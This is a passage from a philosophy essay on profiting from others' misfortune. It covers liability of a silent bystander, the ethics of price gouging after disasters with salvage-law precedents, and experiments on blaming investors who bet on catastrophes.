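Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, argues against the premise that Quinn, Quong and Frowe share. He sees no reason to think opportunistic killings are in general worse than eliminative ones. Even if they were, he says, people see no difference between the two in some cases involving threats. Thomson's subway cases seem to support him.

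But those cases all set one life against another, so none of the killings is justified. Quinn claims that some killings are harder to justify than others, and that difference may appear only when there is a strong reason to kill. A better test is to put five hikers in front of the boulder. Assuming they may not throw Paul under it, may they shake him off the bridge to escape? Anyone who answers yes has a reason to keep Quinn's distinction. I suspect many people would hesitate, because shaking him off the bridge is still intentionally killing someone who has done nothing.

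### The passer-by who welcomes the boulder

Suppose Paul is back on the bank and will inherit Vera's house. At first he can do nothing to help her, because a high fence stands between them and the boulder is too loud for her to hear a warning. He sees the boulder coming and is delighted.

Whether the gloating Paul is still innocent depends on what "innocent" means. Thomson uses it to mean free of fault, but notes an older technical use in which it means not harming anyone. Paul is harming nobody, and his inheritance doesn't change that. His fault lies in his attitude to Vera's death, which no act or omission of his has made more likely.

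Without the fence and the noise, Paul could shout and Vera would have time to jump clear. If he keeps quiet because he wants the house, he is at fault for what he does as well as for what he feels. It is a further question whether he is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has lost his right not to be harmed in someone's defence. Liability is not the same as deserving punishment. Thomson notes that if Vera could kill an attacker because he deserved it, she could do so even when she had no need to.

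There are three main accounts of what makes a person liable. On the causal account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry associates with Thomson, a person is liable if, unless stopped, he will violate the victim's right by killing her. On the culpability account, he must be blameworthy for the unjust threat he poses. On the responsibility account, which McMahan and Otsuka defend, he must be morally responsible for the threat but need not be blameworthy.

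On the culpability account, a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control toward a pedestrian isn't liable, because she isn't to blame. McMahan thinks she is liable because she knowingly did something risky, and because it is fairer for her to bear the harm from her bad luck than for the pedestrian to bear it. Critics reply that the pedestrian also knew that cars sometimes go out of control.

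| | Causal account | Culpability account | Responsibility account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul gloats but cannot help | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Paul could shout but keeps quiet | Depends on whether silence is a cause | Depends on whether he must pose the threat | Depends on whether he is responsible for the threat continuing |
| Paul blocks the path without knowing it | Seems liable, though Thomson denies it | Not liable | Not liable |
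| Paul blocks the path on purpose | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Paul falls on Vera | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Careful driver loses control | Liable | Not liable | Liable, according to McMahan |

The causal account has trouble with the man who blocks the path. If the malicious blocker is liable because of his causal role, the innocent blocker should be liable too, but Thomson thinks it is wrong to kill the innocent one.

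The silent Paul is at fault but has set nothing in motion, while the falling Paul is about to kill but is not at fault. In *Culpable Bystanders, Innocent Threats and the Ethics of Self-Defense*, Benbaji (2005) considers an account that requires both fault and a causal link, and finds it unattractive. Such an account would protect the falling Paul, and would also protect the silent Paul unless his silence counted as a cause. Benbaji also mentions the view that being part of a threat has no moral importance unless a person is culpable for it, but says its defenders would have to explain why.

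### Can a bystander become liable?

Frowe thinks the silent Paul remains a bystander and so cannot be liable. She gives the example of a woman who sees a child drowning in a lake and does nothing. Frowe agrees that the woman is culpable for breaking her duty to rescue the child, but not for the threat to the child's life. She calls the idea of a morally responsible bystander "conceptually incoherent". On this view, Vera could harm Paul only as the lesser evil, and Frowe would allow her to do no more than moderate harm to him to save one person.

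*Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, a reply to Frowe, argues that she has combined two kinds of bystander. The Paul behind the fence can do nothing to affect what happens to Vera, whereas her death depends on what the Paul who could shout does. He isn't responsible for starting the threat, but he becomes responsible for its continuing when he understands the danger and could end it with little sacrifice.

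The same reasoning applies to people who start a threat by accident, like the squatter whose cigarette set his mattress smouldering. If someone bumps into Paul and makes him knock the boulder loose, Paul isn't responsible for loosening it. But if he then ignores a button that would raise a barrier in front of Vera, he becomes responsible for letting the boulder reach her.

Frowe could reply that Paul's silence has no physical connection to Vera's injuries. But the body of a man who blocks Vera's path has no such connection either, and Frowe counts him as contributing to the threat. If Frowe relies on physical connection, she has to give up that claim, which is one of her most persuasive. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why standing silently in the way should count as contributing when standing silently beside the path should not. The reply to Frowe adds that Paul could be responsible even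 if silence is not a cause, as the woman on the ridge could be.

McMahan also thinks a bystander can be culpable for a threat's continuing without causing it to continue. But he doesn't say that anyone may kill such a bystander.

Suppose Paul has kept quiet for so long that Vera can no longer jump clear. She can still save herself by grabbing his leg and pulling herself up the bank, which will break his ankle. Shouting in time would have been no burden to him. Perhaps he wouldn't have had to accept a broken ankle to save her, but several philosophers, including Cécile Fabre and Victor Tadros, hold that someone who refuses an easy rescue can become liable to a much greater burden than he originally had to bear. Adil Haque disagrees and limits liability to the burden that the original duty required. On his view, Paul's silence would do almost nothing to justify breaking his ankle, since the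 original duty required only a shout.

Fabre and Tadros seem to have the better view. Haque's limit would let Paul benefit from waiting, because each second of silence would make the rescue more burdensome without making him liable for the extra burden. But their view doesn't show that Vera may kill him. McMahan thinks a surgeon may kill a driver who tried to murder someone by running him over, and use the driver's organ to save the victim, because the driver is culpably responsible for a situation in which one of them must die. That driver created the danger, whereas Vera would have faced the boulder even if Paul had never been born, though nobody would then have been there to warn her.

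It is less clear whether Paul's hope of inheriting makes him liable to more harm than someone who kept quiet out of laziness. McMahan and others think a more culpable person can be liable to more harm. Quong denies this for people who threaten others. He thinks a mugger acting under mild coercion is liable to the same defensive force as one acting freely, because both threaten the same right. If his view extends to omissions, Vera is permitted to do no more harm to Paul than to a lazy passer-by.

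Paul could also sit down on the only path out. If he doesn't know that Vera needs it, he endangers her innocently. If he then sees the boulder and stays because he wants the house, he becomes responsible for keeping her there. He is then helping to bring about her death, not just hoping for it, even though he has only remained seated. Frowe can accept this, since Paul was never a bystander on her definition, and she allows that a very culpable indirect threat may be liable to be killed.

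Some philosophers think people can be liable without causing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a firing squad in which only one rifle has real bullets and none of the riflemen know which. If the prisoner could escape only by shooting a man whose rifle is loaded with blanks, that doesn't seem much harder to justify than shooting the man with real bullets. In another case, a lookout sleeps through a bank robbery that the gang would have carried out without him, and a passer-by can save a hostage only by shooting the lookout. Neither case supports harming the Paul behind the fence, because the riflemen were trying to kill, or at least taking part in a killing, and the lookout had joined a gang. Paul has not tried to harm anyone, and the threat is a boulder, so there is no group wrongdoing he could have joined.

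### Using a person and using an event

Vera wants to stay alive, while Paul, behind the fence, wants to inherit her house. Yet she may not shove him under the boulder to save herself, and he wrongs nobody by inheriting if it kills her, however unpleasant his delight. People judge using a person more strictly than using an event because a person, unlike a boulder, has claims over what happens to his body. Paul can object if Vera uses him as a barrier. If he benefits from the boulder, only Vera might object, and her complaint has to be about how he treated her.

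This makes the silent heir harder to classify than he first appears. By Quinn's distinction, his omission is eliminative, because he treats Vera as an obstacle rather than using her, and would get the house just as surely if she vanished. If he kept quiet because he needed her kidney, his omission would be opportunistic. But letting Vera die for a house hardly seems better than letting her die for a kidney, which supports Ross's doubts about the distinction. Quong could avoid this difficulty because his test also covers property, and Paul's plan can't succeed without Vera's house. Quong also accepts that people have a right to easy rescue, so he could say Paul's silence violates the means principle.

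An agent can also use a person just by letting something happen to him. *The Scope of the Means Principle* describes a woman who sees a runaway trolley heading for five people, while a man slips on the ice and slides into its path. She could easily catch him, but she lets him go because his body will slow the trolley and save the five. This seems as wrong as pushing him. If he had instead been in danger from a second trolley, and she had time to stop only one, she could permissibly have saved the five and left him.

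Intentions seem to matter in such cases too. Suppose that catching the man would tear off the woman's arm. She may let him slide to save her arm. But if she is willing to lose it, and lets him slide only so that his body will stop the trolley, she seems to wrong him, although she makes the same movements. Thomson would reject this, since she thinks intentions never determine whether an act is permissible. She argues that a man may give his sick wife what he believes is poison if it is in fact the only cure. Her view is easier to accept in that case, where the wife needs the medicine, than in the trolley case, where it implies that the man on the ice has no complaint about being used to stop the trolley.

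## The seller who raises prices after a hurricane

People who buy from a trader after a disaster agree to his price, unlike the man on the ice, who never agreed to stop a trolley with his body. Many are glad the trader came, but they may still feel that he has used them.

Suppose a hurricane leaves a coastal town without power for two weeks. Dale, who lives three hours inland, buys a generator for $400 and drives it to the town. The trip costs him another $200 in fuel and lost wages. Generators like his normally sell for $500, but he offers this one to Rosa for $2,000. She has a freezer full of food and a diabetic son whose insulin has to stay cold. She would pay up to $5,000, so she accepts Dale's price and buys the generator.

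Like the boat dealer in the flood example, Dale could be to blame only for his terms, not for the disaster.

### Three baselines

Whether Rosa gained from the sale depends on what one compares it with.

| Compared with | Rosa is | Dale is |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $3,000 better off | $1,400 better off |
| A sale at the normal price of $500 | $1,500 worse off | $1,500 better off |
| A sale at $700, which a decent rescuer might charge | $1,300 worse off | $1,300 better off |

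A price of $700 would cover Dale's costs and leave him $100 for his trouble. At the normal price of $500 he would have lost $100, so he probably wouldn't have come. A shop in town that already had a generator in stock could still sell it at the normal price and make a profit.

Dale left Rosa better off than if he had sold her nothing, but $1,300 worse off than if he had charged $700. Both comparisons are accurate, so whether he wronged her depends on what she could rightly expect of him. If he owed her nothing, the right comparison is with no sale. If he owed her fair terms once he offered to sell, the right comparison is with a sale at $700. If he owed her help, he would have wronged her even by staying at home.

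The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) entry defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that a person can do this even in a deal that benefits both sides. In the entry's example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off paying than dying of thirst, but she gains less than she would from a fair deal. Wertheimer thought it mattered little whether we say the seller leaves her worse off than she should be or fails to benefit her as much as he should.

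### What makes a price unfair

One simple test for exploitation is whether the two sides share the gain equally. Dale needs at least $600 and Rosa would pay up to $5,000, so they have $4,400 to divide. An equal split would put the price at $2,800. At $2,000, Dale gets less than a third of the gain, so by this test Rosa is exploiting Dale. The test gives its worst results when the buyer's need is greatest. If Rosa would pay $50,000 because her son would die without the insulin, an equal split would put the price at $25,300.

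Wertheimer looked instead to the price that a competitive market would produce if neither side took special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. For Dale's generators, that price depends on which market we imagine. If many traders could reach the town as cheaply as he did, competition would push the price down towards $600. But if only ten generators could get there in time and a hundred households wanted one, buyers might bid the price up to $2,000 without anyone singling out Rosa.

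John Locke had made a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there was nearly a famine, than in Ostend, as long as the buyers could afford it. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. On this view, Dale may ask $2,000 if generators now sell for that in the town, but he may not offer one to Rosa's neighbour for $700 and then raise the price when he notices the insulin.

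Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters what caused the buyer's need. Hillel Steiner thinks one person exploits another only if an earlier injustice made the lopsided deal possible, so on his view Dale exploits no one if the disaster was purely natural. Robert Goodin thinks people should protect the vulnerable whatever made them vulnerable. Goodin's view seems better here, since Rosa's complaint about the price would hardly be stronger if she learned that a saboteur had cut the power lines.

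A person can profit from a harm without exploiting the victim. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives the example of a builder who charges the normal market price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder earns money because of the crime but doesn't exploit the owner.

### Zwolinski's defence of price gouging

In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that people are largely mistaken to condemn sellers like Dale. He rejects the laws against price gouging and the beliefs that it is wrong and that it shows bad character. His definition, quoted in Giberson's *Price Gouging*, covers raising the price of necessities after an emergency to levels that "appear" unfair or exploitative, which leaves open whether they are.

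Dale did not cause Rosa's need, and she agreed to his price and gained from the deal. Nobody would have blamed him if he had stayed at home, as almost everyone else in the state did. It seems odd to condemn him but not the others, since he was the only one who brought Rosa a generator.

Wertheimer called the principle behind this defence the nonworseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them, provided that one has a right not to deal, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers. The argument for Dale then runs as follows:

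1. Dale may permissibly stay at home.
2. Selling to Rosa for $2,000 benefits both of them, she consents, and it makes nobody else worse off than if he had stayed at home.
3. If it is permissible not to deal with someone, it is also permissible to make a deal that meets these conditions.
4. So Dale may permissibly sell to Rosa for $2,000.

Zwolinski also thinks high prices help people other than the buyer. The philosopher Richard Chappell summarises Zwolinski's reasons in *Is Price-Gouging Good?* (2019). High prices attract new sellers, such as people who buy cheap ice elsewhere and drive it to the disaster area. They also encourage people to use less, so a family might share one hotel room and leave another free. Buyers who could manage without a generator are more likely to leave it for someone who needs it urgently.

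A real case like that of the ice sellers occurred after Hurricane Fran in 1996. Some men drove ice to Raleigh, North Carolina, and asked about $12 a bag, several times what they had paid. Police arrested them, and the economist Michael Munger reported that people in the queue clapped, even though the arrest meant they would get no ice.

The argument about supply depends on whether sellers can respond in time. *Price gouging* (2025), an economics paper, points out that when neither supply nor demand responds much to price, sharp price rises for critical goods can strain poor buyers and give sellers a windfall. If the only bridge into Rosa's town is down, no price will bring in a second truck this week. A higher price then mostly moves money from buyers to whoever already has a generator to sell. Zwolinski could answer that the hope of such profits may lead someone to store generators before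 the next storm.

Many people seem not to have considered these effects. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *The Role of Economic Tradeoffs in Explaining Reactions to Price Surges*, surveyed 7,612 people in the United States and Canada and found widespread disapproval of unregulated price increases. Respondents accepted the increases more readily when the survey drew attention to the economic trade-offs, or when higher prices eventually gave people better access to goods. Some of the hostility to sellers like Dale may come from a belief that they leave fewer goods available rather than from a settled view that their terms are unfair.

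### Can the better act be the wrong one?

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim, including Wertheimer, who named it. Adam Bailey's *The Nonworseness Claim and the Moral Permissibility of Better-Than-Permissible Acts* (2011) examines the general idea behind it. Bailey calls an act "better than permissible" if it would leave others better off than some permissible alternative would. For example, a company is free not to do business in a poor country, but opening a sweatshop there may benefit people more than staying away. The nonworseness claim implies that opening the sweatshop is therefore permissible, which Bailey doubts.

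A rescue case shows why someone might reject the third premise. Two swimmers are drowning in a sea so rough that nobody has a duty to row out to them. A woman rows out anyway and could pull both into her boat with no further risk, but she saves one and leaves the other to drown. Most people would say she acted wrongly, even though it would have been permissible to stay on the beach and she did more good by saving one. The danger of rowing out was a good reason to stay ashore, but not to leave the second swimmer once she had reached them both.

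A critic can say the same about Dale. The long drive and lost wages were good reasons to stay home, but once he is in Rosa's driveway, they justify charging her only about $700, not $2,000.

This works well against a seller who would have come for less. It works less well if Dale would never have given up a day for $100, because then he came only for the extra money. A rule that lets him stay at home or sell for $700, but not sell for $2,000, may leave Rosa without power. If someone had asked her beforehand, she would surely have preferred him to come and charge too much.

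Critics can accept this and still think Dale treats Rosa unfairly. Wertheimer separated how wrong an exploitative deal is from whether anyone else should prevent it. Rosa might reasonably resent both the price and a police officer who turned Dale's truck back at the bridge.

Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler examine the claim that permissible acts are always morally better than impermissible ones, which the case of the swimmers seems to contradict. They consider the claim common sense but describe several cases in which common moral beliefs appear to conflict with it. In *Better but Wrong*, Faraci (2025) argues that some of these conflicts are only apparent.

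Even if Dale's price is unfair, he may not be culpable for charging it. Ferguson argues that a person exploits someone only if he gains unfairly and believes, or should believe, that his gain wrongs the other person. One reason Ferguson gives is that unfair deals are extremely common, and often neither side can tell who is getting too much. If Dale honestly thinks that high prices are the best way to get generators to the town, he may not count as an exploiter. His ignorance is much less of an excuse if he has avoided thinking about it.

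### Fair access to what people need

Jeremy Snyder, a critic of Zwolinski, agrees that markets usually distribute goods efficiently, even after a disaster. According to Giberson, he objects that very high prices keep the poorest people from buying things they need, and that contributing to this fails to respect them. He doesn't object to steep prices as such. *Reading Guide #25*, a university handout on his article, mentions his example of a New Year's Eve party at a ski resort. Someone who can't afford the party can spend the evening elsewhere, but Rosa's son needs his insulin.

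Snyder thinks merchants should limit both their price increases and how much each customer can buy. Without a purchase limit, low prices would let the first few customers empty the shelves.

Zwolinski replied that this would give the goods to different people without making the result any fairer. It would also do nothing to relieve the emergency, whereas high prices show distant sellers what the town needs and give them a reason to bring it. He had already argued that laws against gouging are themselves disrespectful, because they override what buyers and sellers have freely chosen. Snyder (2009) answered that efficiency matters only as a means to giving everyone fair access to enough of what a minimally flourishing life requires.

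Suppose a shop has only ten generators and sells them for $500, one to a household. They go to the first ten people in the queue, some of whom may only want to keep their beer cold. At $2,000 those people are more likely to stay at home, but so is a man with little money whose wife needs a machine to breathe. Neither price reliably gets the generators to the people who need them most. Which price does better depends on how unequal the town is and how much the households' needs differ.

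Chappell suggests keeping prices high and giving poor people money so they can afford to buy. He sees no reason why merchants should bear the cost of helping them when many richer people are doing nothing for the town. This is a good answer to the claim that Dale in particular must make the distribution fair. But Chappell's proposal helps the man with $300 only if the money reaches him before the ten generators are gone.

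Snyder's objection also concerns different victims from Wertheimer's. Rosa got the generator she needed, so the people with the strongest complaint are those who couldn't pay. But they wouldn't have got a generator from Dale if he had stayed at home either, so Snyder still has to explain what is wrong with the nonworseness claim. He tries to do so by looking at sellers' motives and long-term character, but Giberson doubts that these have much to do with whether raising prices is itself immoral.

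### The duty of easy rescue

Elizabeth Brake disputes the first premise instead. In *Price gouging and the duty of easy rescue* (2020), she argues that the basic wrong in price gouging is failing to help people in danger when helping would be easy. If Dale has a duty to help Rosa in this way, he isn't free to stay at home, and the comparison with staying at home can't excuse his price.

Brake applied the argument to Texas in an article for The Conversation after the winter storm of February 2021, when some hotels with power were asking $1,000 a night. Her example is a hiker who offers his spare water to a badly dehydrated stranger for a large sum. If the stranger can't pay, he will leave her without water that he doesn't need, so Brake thinks even making the offer on those terms violates his duty. She doesn't think sellers have to give their goods away, because they and their employees also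 need to earn a living.

The argument avoids some difficulties about fair prices, since Brake doesn't need to show that $2,000 is exploitative. It also explains why a high price for insulin seems worse than a high price for champagne. And it applies differently to large companies than to individual entrepreneurs. A national chain with a warehouse near the town can probably hold its prices steady at little cost, while Dale would have to give up a day's work and drive into a disaster area.

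That makes Brake's argument weakest against the seller Zwolinski most wants to defend. Driving three hours with a generator is not an easy rescue, so Dale probably did nothing wrong by considering whether to stay at home. Once he arrives, helping is much easier, and he may have a duty to help that he didn't have that morning. But a seller who expects to have that duty when he arrives has another reason not to set out.

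Scarcity also poses a difficulty for Brake's argument. If Dale has one generator and twenty households need it, he will leave nineteen without power whatever he charges. His price affects whom he rescues, not how many, and a duty to rescue doesn't obviously tell him whom to choose. The argument is much stronger when a seller has plenty of stock and turns away people who can't pay, because he could easily have supplied them.

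### Bargains with ships in distress

Courts have long dealt with a version of Dale's bargain at sea, where there may be only one rescuer for hundreds of miles. A well-known example is *Post v. Jones*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in its December 1856 term.

The whaling ship *Richmond* had been at sea for three years and had an almost full cargo when it ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait in August 1849. The crew got ashore, but the coast was barren, and ice would close the sea within about three weeks. The nearest safe port was 5,000 miles away, in what is now Hawaii. Three other whaling ships arrived, none quite full. The captain of one agreed to take some of the crew, but said he would take oil only if the *Richmond*'s captain put it up for auction.

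At the auction, one captain bid a dollar a barrel and the others bid 75 cents. The wreck and its tackle sold for five dollars. No money changed hands. The three ships loaded the oil and whalebone and sailed home, and the owners of the *Richmond* later sued two of them for the cargo.

In *Jones et al. v. The Richmond* (1853), the District Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the sale because the captain had acted out of extreme necessity. The Supreme Court held that the sale was void because there had been no market and no competition, and "one party had absolute power, and the other no choice but submission".

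The buyers had defended themselves with an argument much like the nonworseness claim. They said they had no obligation to save the cargo, and that the owners were better off with a low price than with a total loss. The court answered that this "proves too much", since it would justify every sale to a rescuer. That reply has some force, but a defender of the nonworseness claim would accept that consequence.

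The court still let the buyers keep half the value of the cargo they had saved as salvage, the reward for rescuing property at sea. It also allowed them the cost of carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York. This was meant to compensate them generously for the distance and for the whales they might have caught if they had stayed.

An English court reached a similar result in *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903). Two ships were sheltering from bad weather when one dragged her anchors and came dangerously close to the other. The master of a tug offered help on the terms "£1,000 or no rope", and the captain agreed. The judge set the agreement aside as inequitable and awarded £200 instead. In Canada, an Exchequer Court judge said in 1896 that he would always be disposed to set aside a contract if a rescuer had used extortionate demands to obtain excessive payment from a ship in distress.

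But a high price isn't always enough to invalidate a contract. In *The Elfrida* (1896), the Fifth Circuit considered a $22,000 contract to free a stranded steamer worth about $70,000. It held that courts could set aside an excessive salvage bargain without the proof of fraud or duress needed to invalidate an ordinary contract. The Supreme Court still upheld the $22,000 in 1898. The salvors would have earned nothing if they had failed, and the Court thought that people who take such a risk may charge far more than the work alone is worth.

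*More on Unconscionability and Price Gouging Law* uses another distinction in salvage law to connect these cases to petrol stations. Courts allow much larger payments to professional salvors, who invest in equipment and stand ready to help, than to rescuers who happen to be passing. By that reasoning, a trader who stores generators all year in case of a hurricane could fairly charge more than a man who finds a spare one in his garage.

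The comparison with Dale is imperfect in two ways. A high price after a hurricane may bring more generators to the town, but the price of oil at that auction could not have brought more ships through the ice in time. And a salvor who doesn't bargain can still expect a court to reward him well, whereas no court will pay Dale for driving to the town, so his reward has to come from the price. The salvage cases are therefore better evidence that unfair terms can be wrong than that Dale should charge no more than $700.

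They also show that a rule about fair terms doesn't depend on a duty of rescue. Maritime law has long had both. Under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a ship's master must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea if he can do so without serious danger to his own ship and the people aboard. He normally has no duty to save cargo, but if he agrees to save it, a court can change or cancel the contract if it was made under the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable.

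### Price-gouging laws

The United States has no general federal law against price gouging, but in the article on the Texas storm, Brake counted 36 states that ban it during disasters. Pennsylvania treats an increase of more than 20 per cent as evidence of gouging, and Alabama uses 25 per cent. Florida bans "unconscionable" prices and compares the price with the average over the 30 days before the emergency. Texas law refers to "exorbitant or excessive" prices for necessities such as food, fuel and medicine.

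When a price-gouging law sets no numerical limit, sellers may struggle to know what they can charge. In 2008, petrol in Knoxville, Tennessee, reached $4.99 a gallon on the weekend when Hurricane Ike came ashore hundreds of miles away. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticises these laws, says the state's attorney general asked residents to report suspected gouging while prices were rising almost everywhere in the country.

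California has one of the stricter rules. Once officials declare an emergency, sellers of many necessities generally may not raise their prices by more than 10 per cent, unless their own costs have gone up. The limit also covers rents. A violation can bring up to a year in jail and a $10,000 fine.

California's governor declared an emergency on 7 January 2025, as fires spread through Los Angeles. About two weeks later, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a criminal charge against an estate agent. Bonta alleged that after a couple who had lost their home in the Eaton fire applied to rent a house, the agent told them the rent had gone up by 38 per cent, and they decided not to take the house.

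The charge and the limit would have been the same whether lightning or an arsonist had started the fire that burned the couple's home. The law also didn't require the owner to offer the house for rent. California therefore lets people refuse to deal with disaster victims but punishes them for some deals that the victims might prefer to no deal, a combination that the nonworseness claim rules out as a matter of morality.

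A shop in California that normally sold generators for $500 could charge up to $550 during an emergency if its costs had not changed. Under a separate rule, people like Dale, who start selling an item only after the declaration, generally may not charge more than 50 per cent above what it cost them. If that cost includes only the $400 he paid for the generator, his limit is $600, which just covers his expenses and gives him no reason to make the trip. If it also includes the cost of the drive, he can charge up to $900 and make $300.

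## The investor who bets on an earthquake

Dale made his money by dealing with people the hurricane had hurt, but an investor can profit from a disaster without meeting a victim. Suppose a fund manager buys a bond that will become valuable if a severe earthquake strikes a certain country in the next two years. He can't cause the earthquake, and he sells nothing to the survivors. If he does wrong, it isn't by charging too much, and it is hard to say whom he wrongs.

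Many people still think the investor deserves some blame. *Benefiting From Misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) reports four online experiments that tested this. The psychologists had in mind Greg Lippmann, a Deutsche Bank trader who advised investors to bet that American homeowners would default on their mortgages. Lippmann neither caused the defaults nor meant to cause them, and the leading psychological theories of blame require at least one of these. The researchers mostly used natural disasters in their stories because participants might believe that a bet can cause a financial crisis, but not an earthquake.

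### Four experiments

In the first experiment, 97 people read about Mr Green, who manages money at a large financial firm and invests in "catastrophe bonds". In the version 60 of them read, the bonds were worth little unless an earthquake struck a poor country, and one did, with terrible results. In the version the other 37 read, the bonds gained value as long as no earthquake came, and none came. Mr Green made money in both. Participants rated how wrong his action was and how much blame he deserved on scales from 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The mean was 4.33 when he profited from the earthquake and 2.35 when he profited from its absence. Participants also thought worse of his character in the first version, but the difference in blame remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

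To rule out the possibility that reading about a catastrophe simply makes people more inclined to blame someone, the researchers told 200 American adults about Mr Brown, a wealthy investor with a position in a company called Widgetron. In some versions he expected the share price to rise. In others he sold the shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The price then went from $15 to either $25 or $5, and he made or lost several million dollars. The short seller scored 3.68 for blame and the ordinary investor 2.55. The direction of the price change made no detectable difference. Participants blamed the short seller about as much when the price rose, and nothing bad had happened to Widgetron, as when it fell.

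The researchers think people blame Mr Green because he gave himself a reason to hope for a disaster. They call a desire for other people to come to harm a "wicked desire", and suggest that people think it is wrong to do something that produces one. Mr Green probably didn't want an earthquake until he bought the bonds.

The third experiment, with 116 American adults, tested this explanation by changing what Mr Green stood to gain. The disaster was now a hurricane, and participants never learned whether it struck. In two of the four versions, his firm's profit depended on the bonds. In the other two, he bought them as a hedge to offset losses on the firm's other investments, so the firm would do equally well with or without a hurricane.

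| When the bonds pay | Firm's overall profit | How much he seems to want a hurricane (1–9) | Blame (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a hurricane strikes | Depends on the hurricane | 7.35 | 4.78 |
| If a hurricane strikes | Hedged | 2.72 | 2.26 |
| If no hurricane strikes | Depends on the hurricane | 1.20 | 2.76 |
| If no hurricane strikes | Hedged | 2.92 | 2.45 |

The hedged manager bought the same bonds as the speculator and got the lowest blame score of the four. The researchers also tested whether participants half-believed that wanting a hurricane could cause one. They asked whether Mr Green had somehow affected what would happen or changed the likelihood of a hurricane, and the answers didn't differ between the versions.

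The fourth experiment tested another explanation, that people who have decided Mr Green is a bad man blame him for anything he does. In it, 145 American adults read that he bought his bonds one day and sold them the next because his firm suddenly needed cash. Some then judged the purchase and others the sale. Buying bonds that paid after an earthquake scored 4.58, but selling them scored 3.35, close to the scores for buying (3.26) and selling (3.08) bonds that paid if there was no earthquake. Participants had a lower opinion of Mr Green when he had bought the disaster bonds, yet they blamed him more only for the purchase, which gave him a stake in the earthquake.

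Inbar and colleagues also consider the psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory that people are outraged when money mixes with sacred values such as human life. But participants hardly blamed someone who bet that an earthquake wouldn't happen, even though he too was making money from a matter of life and death.

### How far to trust the results

The basic effect appeared in all four experiments, but it was mild. The highest average, 4.78, is below 5, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant didn't think Mr Green had done something seriously wrong. Participants also disagreed a lot. In the fourth experiment, the standard deviation for buying the disaster bonds was 2.57 points, so some people condemned the purchase strongly while others saw nothing wrong with it. The participants were Americans doing small paid tasks on a website, and other people might react differently.

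The fourth experiment is the weakest statistically. The standard test for whether the kind of bond changed people's reactions to buying and selling was not significant (p = 0.18). The researchers relied instead on comparing the one group they expected to stand out with the other three (p = 0.003). That is defensible because their theory predicted this pattern, but I wouldn't put much weight on the result alone.

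A more serious difficulty is that the hedge removed both Mr Green's reason to want a hurricane and his prospect of profiting from one, so participants might object to the profit itself, whatever he wants. The more they thought he wanted the hurricane, the more they blamed him, which supports the researchers' explanation. But they had answered questions about his desires just before they rated his blame, and those questions may have led them to connect the two. It would help to know how people judge a manager who stands to make a fortune from an earthquake but whom nobody would suspect of hoping for one, because his daughter lives in the country's capital.

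Real catastrophe bonds also work the opposite way from Mr Green's. An insurer with many customers in Florida might raise $100 million from investors and pay them a high rate of interest. If a severe enough hurricane strikes before the bond expires, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay its customers' claims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back. So investors in real catastrophe bonds have good reason to hope for good weather, like the version of Mr Green whom participants hardly blamed. This doesn't invalidate the experiments, because participants judged the bonds in the story, but the results aren't evidence that people object to the actual market.

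### Reluctance to make the bet oneself

Inbar later studied with two psychologists at Leiden University whether people avoid such bets themselves. Lelieveld, Inbar and Van Dijk (2018), in *Explaining Reluctance to Benefit from Others' Misfortune*, began with the original Dutch version of the television game *Deal or No Deal*. The contestant owns one of 26 closed cases, which contain prizes from one cent to five million euros, and hopes that the cases opened during the game contain small sums. Until 2010, audience members opened those cases and won a bonus if they guessed what was inside. The bonus didn't depend on the size of the prize, so audience members had no financial reason to prefer one guess to another.

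The researchers recorded 675 guesses from 27 episodes. While the contestant was still playing, the guesses averaged about €60,000 below the mean of the remaining prizes. After the contestant had sold the case to the bank, when a big prize in another case could no longer hurt the contestant, the guesses averaged about €315,000 above that mean.

In a laboratory version, 104 students in Toronto could bet up to $3 on whether another player would draw a winning marble. When the odds slightly favoured the player, 79 per cent bet on the player to win. When the odds were slightly against the player, only 31 per cent bet on the player to lose, and 57 per cent bet on a win even though it was the worse bet. This kindness cost them little, since a $3 bet on the less likely result was worth only about 28 cents less on average than the same bet on the more likely one. Professional short sellers evidently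 overcome their reluctance when more money is involved.

Surprisingly, people seem to avoid betting on a stranger's loss because they feel that the bet could help cause it. In a third study, 42 of 58 students in Leiden chose the guess that would not pay them for a stranger's loss. They were no more concerned to avoid wicked desires than students in a control game in which nobody lost anything, but they agreed more with statements such as "my guess could influence which ball comes out of the cage" (3.07 against 1.90 on a seven-point scale). In a fourth study, 75 per cent avoided betting on the other person's loss before the ball was drawn, but only 55 per cent did so when it had been drawn and they hadn't seen it, when they could no longer imagine causing the result, though they could still hope for it. A final study found that people were about as reluctant in private (34 out of 50) as when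 the other player would see their guess (36 out of 50), so they weren't just protecting their reputations.

The measure of magical belief is imperfect because it included the statement "I did not want to bring misfortunes to the other" as a reason for the choice, which someone might accept out of simple consideration. Still, the change after the draw is hard to explain without magical belief. People seem to condemn others for wanting a disaster but avoid such bets themselves partly from a vague fear of causing one. That fear is mistaken, so a person's own discomfort about buying Mr Green's bonds is poor evidence that buying them is wrong.

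### Is it wrong to want an earthquake?

The argument against Mr Green is that buying the bonds makes him want an earthquake, and that wanting one is a fault even if he cannot cause one.

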